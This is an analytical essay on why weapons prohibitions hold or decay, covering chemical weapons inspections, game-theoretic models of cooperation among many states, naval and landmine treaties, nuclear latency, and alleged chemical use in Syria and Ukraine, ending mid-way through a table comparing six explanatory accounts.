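Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) announced that it had now verified the destruction of every declared stock, a total of 72,304 tonnes.

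Russia and the United States, which together had held more than nine-tenths of that total, both missed the treaty's deadlines by years. Inspectors at the destruction plants let other members see that the work was continuing. Without the inspectors, those members might well have suspected the two countries of keeping their weapons.

Inspections do not by themselves explain why the chemical ban succeeded where the biological one failed. The two superpowers negotiated the biological convention in the middle of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspections almost on principle. By 1990, before the chemical convention existed, they had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Inspectors helped each side trust that the other was doing so, but both already wanted to disarm.

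The technologies differ as well. Chemical arsenals contained thousands of tonnes of agent in shells and tanks, while a biological programme can restart from a few frozen vials. Vaynman and Volpe's two questions do not capture this difference. Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons receive identical scores, since both are hard to tell from civilian work, have few military uses and rely on technology found throughout the economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe class chemical weapons as a technology that inspectors can handle and biological weapons as one that they cannot. This is the only case where they claim only moderate support.

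Coe and Vaynman's argument explains the failure of a later attempt to add inspections to the biological convention better than it explains the original convention. In 2001, after years of talks, the United States rejected a draft agreement, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats but might expose defensive research and company secrets. When the original convention was negotiated, the United States could not monitor Soviet laboratories from outside, so the model predicts that there would be no agreement without inspections. Coe and Vaynman could reply that there was no real agreement, because the Soviet Union never stopped its weapons program. Even so, the United States and Britain accepted a ban they could not verify, probably because they no longer wanted the weapons.

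### Restraint without inspectors, and cheating despite them

Fear of detection does not seem to be the main thing holding states back, since armies have used germs less often than gas. A germ attack is easier to deny than most other attacks because an outbreak of plague can look natural. But Japan's attacks in China during the Second World War are the only well-documented large-scale use of biological weapons by a modern army. The Soviet Union built a huge biological arsenal that it was not supposed to have and, as far as anyone has shown, did not use it in war.

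Part of the reason is that germs are poor battlefield weapons. They act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own troops, as reportedly happened to Japan in 1942. But Soviet leaders evidently thought them worth spending a great deal of money on. Fear of retaliation may be another reason. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said his country would keep its promise not to use gas or germs but was "fully prepared" to use them against an enemy that did. Revulsion at spreading disease may have mattered too, though it did not stop thousands of Soviet scientists from working on germ weapons.

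Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed what it declared, but they cannot easily find what it left out. The treaty lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, yet no government used this power in the treaty's first twenty-five years. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and inspectors oversaw their destruction, but the inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration and the gas attacks continued. Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which a state may lawfully keep for purposes such as treating water.

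In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock of chemical weapons. Six months later someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. A few grams of such an agent are enough for an assassination, and no practical system of inspections could rule out a hidden supply that small. But to fight a war with gas, an army would need many shells, trained troops and storage sites, which inspectors are much more likely to find.

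## Is a prohibition harder to keep when more states can build the weapon?

Many political scientists expect a prohibition to become harder to keep as more states become able to build the weapon. If only two states can build it, only two governments need to hold back, but if fifty can, all fifty must hold back and each has to believe that the other forty-nine will.

### Why numbers should matter

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes several ways that having more states makes cooperation harder. Bargaining becomes more complicated because each government has to work out what all the others want and will do. Two governments found a way out of the Cuban missile crisis, but the larger group involved in the crisis of summer 1914 failed to find one. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of states, from one pair among two states to ten among five and 36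 among nine.

A larger group of states able to build the weapon is more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot control its own officials or misreads what others are doing. Identifying a violator is also harder when more states could be responsible. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain argued that Russia was the likely source of the nerve agent. A Russian spokeswoman replied by naming several other countries that could have made it, which would not have helped Russia's case if only one state had been able to make the agent.

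Cheating also becomes harder to punish when more states can build the weapon. Oye imagines twenty prisoners, any one of whom can confess and get all the others convicted. If the prisoners respond to one confession by confessing themselves next time, they also hurt those who kept silent. Similarly, if a state rebuilds its gas stocks because one rival cheated, it alarms neighbours that did not cheat.

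Each state may also hope that another will do the punishing. Suppose each of n states gains v if anyone punishes a violator, and the state that does so pays a cost c, which is smaller than v. A single state would always act. With more states, suppose they all behave alike and each waits with probability q. In equilibrium, acting and waiting must be equally attractive:

v − c = v × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

The left side is the payoff from acting. The right side is the payoff from waiting, which is v unless all the others wait as well. So qⁿ⁻¹ = c/v, and the chance that nobody acts is:

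qⁿ = (c/v)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

In the game theory model called the volunteer's dilemma, each state would rather let another punish a violation, so there is a chance that none does. If the burden of punishing is half the benefit, that chance is 25 percent with two states, 42 percent with five and 46 percent with nine. Most of the increase comes from the first few extra states, and the problem disappears if everyone expects one particular state to act.

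As a remedy, Oye proposes an international institution that defines violations and organizes states to punish only the violator. In theory, any number of players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough and can see what the others do.

### Fifty years without a breach

The risk of a breach could grow quickly as more actors become able to build the weapon. Suppose each capable actor has a 1 percent chance of breaking a ban in any year, regardless of what the others do. The probability that n actors all keep it for t years is then 0.99 to the power n × t. Over fifty years, that is about 0.37 for two actors (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 0.01 for nine (0.99⁴⁵⁰). On average, the first breach comes after about fifty years with two actors and after less than twelve with nine.

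These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the chance of fifty years without a breach under some others.

| Yearly chance of a breach | Two actors | Nine actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% each, independently | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% each, independently | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1% that all break the ban together, otherwise none | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 5% for one actor, 0.1% for each of the others | 0.07 | 0.05 |

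Enforcement can move a group from the first row towards the second. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection, to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. The number of actors makes no difference in the third row, because those actors would break a ban only in a general war that involved them all.

In the last row, one reckless state accounts for nearly all of the result, and adding seven cautious ones barely changes it. The number of states still matters indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless one. If each state had a 5 percent chance of being reckless, the chance of at least one would be about 10 percent among two states and 37 percent among nine.

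The calculation also stops at the first breach, though a ban can survive one. Governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention five years after Iraq gassed Halabja.

### Five navies

Although the Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships without banning them, it is a good test of whether a small group of states can restrain itself. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These five powers owned nearly all the world's modern battleships. The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany, and Soviet Russia could not afford to compete. The five settled the terms in about three months, scrapped many ships and mostly stopped building new battleships for a decade.

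Even five states were too many to agree on the next set of limits. The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the navies built more. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits for smaller warships. France and Italy stayed out of that part because Italy demanded equality with France, which France refused. The other three then insisted on a clause that let them build more if shipbuilding by a country outside the agreement threatened them.

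France and Italy also show how a state's response to one rival can provoke another rival. Germany began building a small but powerful armoured ship in 1929. France responded with a fast battleship in 1932, Italy responded to France with two larger ones in 1934, and France began a larger one of its own the next year.

Japan's departure had much less to do with the number of states in the treaty. Its navy resented having a smaller quota than the British and American navies, and it would have had the same complaint in a treaty among three powers. Agreements between two states can also lapse. Dziennik.pl's *Trwa światowy wyścig po broń jądrową. Ten raport otwiera oczy* reports that New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. American officials had complained for years that the treaty left out China, whose arsenal was growing, so the presence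 of a third power may have made a two-state limit less attractive. But Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

### Many states could build the bomb

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012. Ten of them acquired arsenals, and one, South Africa, later dismantled its own. Scholars call the capacity without the weapon nuclear latency. In a talk at UCLA, Fuhrmann gave a newer count of 33 countries and said that in nearly every year of the nuclear age, far more states could have built the bomb than had done so.

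Counts of states able to build nuclear weapons depend on what "able" means. A state with a small laboratory for separating plutonium may still be years from a usable weapon. Sagan (2010) considers it clearly misleading for Greenpeace to state that 35 to 40 countries could build nuclear weapons within several months.

Prohibitions also differ in how many actors could break them. Only states that have nuclear weapons can break the prohibition on using them, and at the start of 2026 there were nine, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in The Indian Express' *India deploys active nuclear warheads*. Since Nagasaki, these nine have had the bomb for a combined total of roughly 500 state-years without using it in war. If each state had an independent 1 percent chance of using it each year, the chance of no use over that period would be below 1 percent. Even at 0.6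 percent a year, it would be only about 5 percent. Either the true risk has been lower than that, or the states' choices are linked, or the world has been very lucky.

The prohibition on acquiring nuclear weapons covers many more states that are able to build them, and about two-thirds of those in Fuhrmann and Tkach's count never built an arsenal. Alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably explain much of this. The ability to build a bomb may also bring some of the benefits of having one. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that other states are less likely to start military disputes with countries that have this ability. But these countries also tend to be rich and to have strong allies, which could have the same effect.

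*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) argues that latency is most useful to a state that can make the material for a bomb, can reassure others that it is not building one, and has enough at stake for its threats to be believable. Fuhrmann thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed on all three counts. An earlier article in War on the Rocks observes that most American allies who talk about arming want a stronger promise of protection and never build the weapon, though France did build one. Iran had the technology but could not reassure its enemies, and Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025.

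Germany could build nuclear weapons far more easily than North Korea could at the start of its programme, but of the two, only North Korea has built them. A count of capable states does not capture this difference, which depends on what each government fears, who protects it and what it would lose by breaking the rule.

### Keeping the number small

Governments can also try to stop others from gaining the ability to build the weapon. For nuclear weapons, the hardest part is usually getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so suppliers concentrate on restricting the equipment for making them. PIR Center's *Nuclear Newcomers Club* calls South Korea one of the most obvious candidates to become the next nuclear-armed state, but notes that it has no plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Without such plants, South Korea could not make a bomb quickly,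 even though it has a large nuclear power industry and plenty of engineers.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test showed why suppliers had to work together, and the main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common rules for sales. Suppliers can agree on rules more easily than all possible buyers can agree on a treaty, because far fewer states export the technology than might want it.

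But suppliers can cheat as well. Oye describes CoCom, a committee through which Japan and the members of NATO limited sales of military technology to the Soviet Union. Members agreed on a list of restricted exports, so they knew which sales were breaches and did not need to retaliate over others. Yet in the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet navy machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One seller can undo years of restraint by the others, and its buyers may then sell the technology too.

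Supplier controls also work less well when customers stop trusting their suppliers. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's uranium enrichment capacity and that the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Some countries are therefore considering enrichment plants of their own. They may only want secure fuel for their reactors, but any country that builds a plant could also use it to make material for a bomb.

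### The problem of gas

Chemical weapons are the hardest case for the theory that a prohibition is harder to keep when more states can build the weapon. Mustard gas is First World War technology, and any state with a substantial chemical industry could probably make it. Even a Japanese religious cult, Aum Shinrikyo, made sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing thirteen people. Yet nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and only eight members have ever declared stockpiles.

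If fifty states could make gas, which is a conservative estimate, and each had a 1 percent chance of breaching the convention in any year, we would expect fourteen or fifteen breaches since it took effect in 1997. International investigators have found only one member, Syria, to have used gas repeatedly in war. The United States has also accused Russia and Sudan of using chemical weapons, and hidden stocks would not be counted. But even if all the accusations are true, the record is much better than this simple model predicts.

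This is partly because some of these states never wanted gas, and because the two with by far the largest stocks had already agreed to destroy most of those stocks.

Another reason may be that one state's gas does not greatly endanger the others. A modern army has masks and protective suits, and a state without gas can usually answer with aircraft and missiles. No neighbour of Syria is known to have started making gas because Syria used it. By contrast, a new Italian battleship left France weaker unless it built one too, and one country's nuclear weapons can make its rivals want their own. The number of capable states should therefore matter most when a single violation makes it dangerous for other states to keep the rule.

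### Treaties without the great powers

Negotiators can make bargaining easier by leaving out the states most likely to object. Bower has studied what happens when they do, using the landmine ban as a hard case because theories that rely on enforcement by leading states predict that such a treaty will achieve little. He argues that a treaty belongs to a wider set of legal and social expectations, which put pressure on governments whether or not they have joined.

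Bower's later book adds a second case, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which took effect despite American opposition. According to E-International Relations, he questions whether negotiators should offer concessions at the start to bring every state in. The court is only a partial parallel because it can prosecute people from non-member states for crimes on a member's territory, while the landmine treaty gives no one such power over outsiders.

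The record on mines partly supports Bower. More than fifty states once produced them, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or kept the right to. In 2021, a year after the Trump administration loosened American limits on mines, Bower and Naomi Egel argued that the ban had nevertheless endured in American policy. But in 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

Most members could accept a treaty without Russia because Russian mines did not threaten them. Canada, for example, is no less safe for giving up its mines while Russia keeps millions. Finland and Poland, however, face a possible land invasion, in which mines would help them hold a long border. Both have now left the treaty, as have Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also border Russia.

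## What makes a prohibition decay after it is broken or challenged?

Between late December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland became the first countries to leave the Ottawa landmine treaty. Their departures could be the start of a collapse, or a local exception that leaves the ban intact elsewhere. Which we should expect depends on what makes a norm decay, and scholars disagree about that.

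### Power, arguments and motives

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, argue that a challenge is more likely to succeed when the challengers are stronger than the states defending the norm. The outcome then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its environment is. If a norm is vague and its environment is stable, states reinterpret it to cover less, and it survives in a weaker form. A precise norm in a changing environment dies because states cannot reinterpret it to fit. Precision is therefore a weakness in this theory, whereas Legro counted it as part of a norm's strength. Panke and Petersohn illustrate the theory with six cases, which is not many when the outcome depends on power, precision and environment together.

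In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues look instead at what the challengers argue. They studied six cases:

- the ban on torture
- the responsibility to protect, a principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its own people from atrocities
- the duty to prosecute international crimes, as set out in the treaty of the International Criminal Court
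- the moratorium on commercial whaling
- privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to raid enemy trade
- the transatlantic slave trade

*International Norm Disputes* finds that a norm is likely to weaken when challengers dispute its validity, meaning that they deny its central claim. A dispute about application, meaning whether an accepted norm covers a particular case, does not weaken the norm unless the dispute becomes permanent. For example, a government that says keeping a prisoner awake for days is not torture is disputing application, while one that says states may torture terrorists is disputing validity. In the book's four contemporary cases, challengers moved from disputing application to disputing validity when they thought the international institutions in charge were treating them unfairly. In its two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.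 The theory is hard to apply to an ongoing dispute because nobody can yet say whether it will become permanent.

Ryder McKeown drew a similar distinction in 2009, arguing that American officials after 2001 not only broke the ban on torture but also campaigned to have people see torture as a security question. In a 2012 Duck of Minerva blog post, *death to norms*, Charli Carpenter doubts his evidence because it relied on the apathy of the American public and not on how other governments reacted. But she agrees that openly claiming a right to violate a norm differs from violating it and denying it. She adds that activists who force a government to clarify its policy on killing terror suspects may push it into claiming such a right. The landmine campaigners ran the same risk when they demanded that governments publicly justify their mines.

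*How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber 2018) argues that a taboo's durability depends on whether it rests mainly on moral or strategic logic. If people hold back only because they expect others to do the same, the first breach removes their reason for restraint, whereas people who think the weapon is wrong have no reason to change their minds because someone has used it. Moral conviction can also weaken, however, and Gibbons and Lieber cite George Quester's prediction that a nuclear strike with few civilian deaths might make people willing to see nuclear weapons as potentially ordinary.

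Their test case is the norm against bombing cities, which collapsed in the Second World War, and they conclude that the nuclear taboo is much more fragile than most analysts think. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Britain and Germany had only an informal understanding about bombing when the war began, while nuclear restraint has lasted for eighty years. The bombing norm also recovered. In 1977, more than thirty years after the bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo, states agreed on an addition to the Geneva Conventions that forbids attacks on civilians and the area bombing of cities.

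Recoveries of this kind support Percy and Sandholtz's argument that norms rarely die. They examined four norms that other scholars had described as dead or dying: those against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the rule that states must declare war. In each case they found that the norm had become obsolete, changed or been replaced by a new one. They think that norms are resilient because each belongs to a larger structure of related rules, and that a norm disappears completely only when the activity it governs disappears.

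A norm can survive and still restrain very little. Petersohn (2021), in *The anti-mercenary norm and the market for combat force*, finds that a market in combat services has grown since 2013, although the norm against them remains unrevised. Some of those involved still do best by complying, while others do better by violating the norm.

### The submarine rule after 1945

Scholars have reached opposite conclusions about the 1936 submarine rule from the same record. Percy and Sandholtz cite an earlier article by Panke and Petersohn as saying the norm was dead or dying, and argue that it is neither.

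By the end of the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States had all broken the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, the German submarine commander, had violated it by having neutral ships sunk without warning. But the judges did not base his sentence on these breaches, citing a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They also cited the American admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

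No government has repealed the 1936 rule since, but naval lawyers have added exceptions. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an unofficial but influential statement of the law of naval warfare, allows a warship to attack an enemy merchant ship without warning if, for example, the ship carries troops or sails in a convoy with warships. The US Navy's handbook goes further, allowing such an attack if the ship is helping to sustain the enemy's war effort and following the rule would endanger the attacker or prevent it from completing its mission.

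Submarines have sunk very few ships of any kind since 1945. In 1982 an Israeli submarine torpedoed a Lebanese boat carrying refugees and killed 25 people, apparently because the submarine's captain thought fighters were on board. Israel kept the incident secret until 2018. The closest thing to another war on trade was the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, when both sides attacked merchant ships, more than 400 in total, mostly with aircraft, missiles and small boats. The United Nations Security Council condemned attacks on neutral shipping in 1984, but the attacks continued.

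Panke and Petersohn's theory fits the collapse of the submarine rule well, because the rule was precise, the challengers included the strongest navies in the world, and radio and aircraft had made it far more dangerous for a submarine to surface and stop a ship. But the same history also supports Percy and Sandholtz, because the Nuremberg tribunal upheld the rule and later manuals modified it instead of abandoning it. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues would ask what the violators argued. The violators mostly said that armed or escorted merchant ships had lost their protection. That is a dispute about how the rule applies, but it has lasted more than eighty years.

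Whether the norm has decayed depends largely on how we define it. Navies have mostly stopped treating the 1936 procedure as a practical guide in a major war, but governments still accept the broader idea that merchant sailors are not legitimate targets in themselves. For a sailor on a tanker, the American exceptions matter more than that general idea, because almost any cargo helps to sustain the enemy in a long war. American naval officers have discussed whether their submarines could lawfully sink Chinese merchant ships in a war over Taiwan, which shows that they take the law seriously but do not regard such attacks as unthinkable.

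### What has happened to the mine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty now has 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which contributed to *Landmine Monitor 2026*. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines published that report on 24 November. The Landmine Monitor (2025) had counted 166 parties a year earlier, before the five departures took effect and Lebanon joined.

According to The National (2026), Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Poland's planned purchase alone equals more than a quarter of the about 55 million mines that remaining members have destroyed since the treaty began. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* (2026) reports that Lithuania has discussed production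 with Poland and Ukraine.

Ukraine is the only party to the Ottawa treaty that the monitor lists as having used mines. It has also produced them, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones. Russia, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, which never joined the treaty, also used mines, and the monitor lists the United States as a possible user. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that researchers found visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, but the system that may have been used can also scatter anti-personnel mines.

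Members' stockpiles are a better measure of whether they are keeping the mine ban than casualties are, and 157 of the 162 parties report having no stocks. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 10 percent more than in 2024, but the countries with the most casualties, Myanmar and Syria, are not members. Many of the Syrian victims were people returning to land that was already contaminated.

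### How a state can leave

A member can withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty six months after notifying the other members and the United Nations and fully explaining its reasons. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same rule. A member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave on about three months' notice, even in wartime, if it declares that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

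The wartime limit keeps a state from withdrawing during a war, when it is most tempted to break its promise. This also gives a state that expects an invasion a reason to withdraw early, which may have hastened the five departures.

Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it announced that it would instead "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia. The treaty makes no provision for suspension, and Human Rights Watch says that Ukraine's suspension is unlawful and that the country remains fully bound. If other members accepted the suspension, the ban on leaving during war would have little effect, since any member at war could announce a suspension instead.

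### Did the leavers reject the norm?

All five governments cited the growing threat from Russia, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Finland said it remained committed to the treaty's humanitarian objectives but had left because of its defence needs, according to a statement quoted in Counter-IED Report's *clearing the mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. It accepted that mines harm civilians but argued that a country facing Russia, which has never joined the ban, needs them. The United States made a similar argument about Korea in 1997.

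That argument is about exposure to a state outside the treaty, and it resembles a dispute over application more than an attack on validity. The treaty cannot accommodate such arguments because it allows no reservations and no exceptions for dangerous borders. The only lawful choices were to comply or leave. Panke and Petersohn's point about precise norms explains this well. A vaguer treaty might have kept all five as members while letting them mine their borders, though it would also have protected fewer civilians.

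But their theory does not predict that the ban will end, because the challengers are not stronger than its defenders. Five states left and 162 remain. The balance is different within NATO, where the other allies depend on Poland and Finland to defend the alliance's eastern border and have little wish to punish them.

Norway and Lebanon suggest that exposure alone does not force a state out of the treaty. Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed in and criticized the withdrawals. Its border is short and remote, and it hosted the talks that produced the treaty, so leaving would bring it less military benefit and more embarrassment. Lebanon joined during a conflict with Israel, which is not a party. The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, said Lebanon had recognized that protecting civilians means upholding the law. But Lebanon's army does not plan to stop an invasion with minefields,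 and its people have suffered for decades from mines laid by others, so it gave up much less by joining than Finland would have by staying.

The military case for leaving is also disputed. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, quoted by Portal Obronny, said that nobody had presented data during Poland's withdrawal showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. He said military experts credit a combination of several layers of defences. Ploszka is a committed opponent of mines, but the lack of public evidence matters because the argument for leaving depends on mines being effective.

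The actions of the states leaving the landmine ban will show more about the norm than their statements did. A state that stores mines and lays them only if Russia attacks is acting on the argument it gave for leaving. Selling mines abroad would instead mean treating them as ordinary military goods, as armies did before 1992. The exception for Russia's neighbours could also become the kind of permanent dispute that Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues consider damaging, if it lasts as long as Russia is seen as a threat.

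The retreat spread to a second weapon in March 2025, when Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. *Why Europe's withdrawal from humanitarian disarmament treaties could be a win for Russia*, a policy brief from the think tank ECFR, warned of a snowball effect and said the stigma on both weapons seemed to be eroding. It traced some of this to 2023, when the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine and its European allies reacted with a mixture of condemnation and quiet understanding. But no country far from Russia has left either treaty so far, and we might have expected some to do so if governments were simply copying one another.

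### Gas in Syria

The states that withdrew from treaties gave notice, but Syria used chemical weapons while remaining a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and denied doing so. Other states responded in several ways.

| When | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The United States threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus; Syria then agreed to disarm under a deal between Washington and Moscow | Chlorine attacks from 2014, and sarin again by 2017 |
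| April 2017 | The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base | Attacks continued |
| April 2018 | The United States, Britain and France struck three sites linked to chemical weapons | Reports of attacks became rare |
| April 2021 | Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights | Syria kept its hidden weapons |
| July 2026 | The OPCW's executive council restored the rights of a new Syrian government | Inspectors are overseeing the destruction of the remaining stocks |

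The 2013 deal removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal, and the threat of force seems to have been essential to it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* says that President Bashar al-Assad agreed to the deal after the United States began to debate a strike, but held some weapons back. *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, credits Russian intervention and leaves out the American threat.

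It is harder to say why the attacks became rare after 2018. The second round of air strikes may have deterred Assad, but he also had less need for gas. The day after the chlorine attack that provoked the strikes, the rebels in Douma agreed to leave, and by that summer the government had retaken the areas around Damascus. The attacks may not have stopped completely, since the United States accused Syria of another chlorine attack in May 2019.

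Russia protected Syria from stronger measures. In 2017 it vetoed an extension for the international team that had been naming those responsible for chemical attacks. The following year the members of the convention got around the veto by voting to give the OPCW's staff that job in Syria. In 2020 these investigators attributed three attacks from March 2017 to Assad's air force. Under the convention, the members could do little more than condemn Syria and suspend its rights, a step they had never taken against any country.

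Assad broke the ban on chemical weapons, and neither the ban nor the penalties removed him from power. The danger ended only when rebels overthrew him in December 2024. According to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), inspectors had reason to believe that Syria had about 100 sites beyond the 26 it declared in 2013. The new government opened previously hidden sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found. Syria destroyed 42 chemical munitions that August. The new rulers evidently thought the ban was worth honouring, partly because they wanted better relations with the West.

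### Tear gas in Ukraine

Most of the allegations in Ukraine concern CS, a tear gas that is legal for policing but banned as a method of warfare. The Chemical Weapons Convention closed the loophole that American officials had claimed for tear gas in Vietnam, so Russia cannot rely on the same argument. Ukraine says that Russian troops drop gas grenades into trenches and shelters to drive soldiers into the open and shoot them.

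The OPCW confirmed CS tear gas at the front in 2024 but did not say who had used it. On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation of one attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Its experts concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on a Ukrainian position. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, describes the report as the first to connect the gas to the Russian military. Two OPCW-approved laboratories found CS in the samples, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, and the investigators traced that type of grenade to a Russian state factory.

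Vivdych (2026) recounts in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that Russia's envoy to the OPCW said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The OPCW has said that Ukraine's methods met its standards, but this does not amount to endorsing the conclusion about who dropped the grenade. Ukraine also claims more than 14,000 similar cases since 2022, with about 3,000 requiring medical care, but no outside body has verified that total. Western intelligence services had concluded by July 2025 that Russian troops were using tear gas in this way, though these services belong to states that support Ukraine.

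Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that 34 countries and the European Union demanded on 25 November that the use of toxic chemicals in Ukraine stop and that the OPCW identify those responsible. The United States and Britain have imposed sanctions on Russian officials and organizations. Even so, Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* says that Russian forces continue to use toxic chemicals on the battlefield. It adds that the norm against chemical weapons is under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and cites reports of more systematic chemical use in Sudan.

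No government has threatened to bomb Russia for using tear gas, although three threatened to bomb Syria for using deadlier agents. Russia has nuclear weapons, and its opponents are already trying to avoid a direct war with it. Panke and Petersohn's emphasis on power is useful here because a strong violator can absorb penalties that might change a weaker one's behaviour.

Yet Russia has not claimed a right to use gas. It denies using it and accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. By Carpenter's distinction, this denial damages the prohibition less than an open claim would, though it does not protect soldiers from tear gas in the trenches. Members have also strengthened the rules after violations. In 2019, the year after the Salisbury poisoning, they added nerve agents of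 the type used there to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, and Russia accepted the decision.

On 24 November 2026, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council. Russia received 46 votes, while Poland won 117 and Estonia 111, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. Both winners had left the landmine treaty less than a year earlier. Many governments were probably voting against Russia's invasion as much as its use of gas, but they evidently did not think that leaving one weapons treaty, with notice and stated reasons, disqualified a country from overseeing another.

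## Which account fits the historical record best?

To compare the accounts fairly, we have to ask whether each one predicts violations as well as restraint, using facts an observer could have known beforehand. By 1944, for example, an observer could have known that American factories outproduced Japan's and that American bombers were coming within range of Tokyo. Someone who already knows the outcome can always find a reason for it, attributing an army's decision to keep its gas in storage to fear of retaliation, or its decision to use the gas to the enemy's apparent weakness.

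### Ten episodes and six accounts

Each account relies on a condition that should produce restraint. In the table, an account predicts restraint where its condition was present and a violation where it was missing. The conditions are:

- Norm life cycle: most states, including the critical ones, had accepted the rule.
- Moral stigma: revulsion at the weapon was widespread.
- Fear of retaliation: the enemy could answer in kind.
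- Military culture: the weapon had little place in the service's plans.
- Verification: other states could detect secret cheating in time to respond.
- Number of capable actors: no more than five states could build the weapon. This cut-off is arbitrary, but five navies did manage to limit their battleships in 1922.

"Silent" means the account does not cover that kind of case or the facts were mixed. For Japan, an account has to explain why the army treated two enemies differently.

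| Episode | Outcome | Life cycle | Stigma | Retaliation | Culture | Verification | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and gas, 1915 | Violation | Contradicted | Silent | Contradicted | Contradicted | Silent | Predicted |
| Japan and gas, 1937–45 | Used on China, not on the United States | Contradicted | Contradicted | Predicted | Contradicted | Silent | Contradicted |
| German submarines, 1939 | Violation | Contradicted | Contradicted | Silent | Predicted | Silent | Predicted |
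| British bombing of German towns, 1940 | Violation | Predicted | Silent | Contradicted | Predicted | Silent | Predicted |
| Britain, Germany and gas, 1939–45 | Restraint | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Silent | Contradicted |
| United States and gas, 1945 | Restraint | Silent | Predicted | Contradicted | Silent | Silent | Contradicted |
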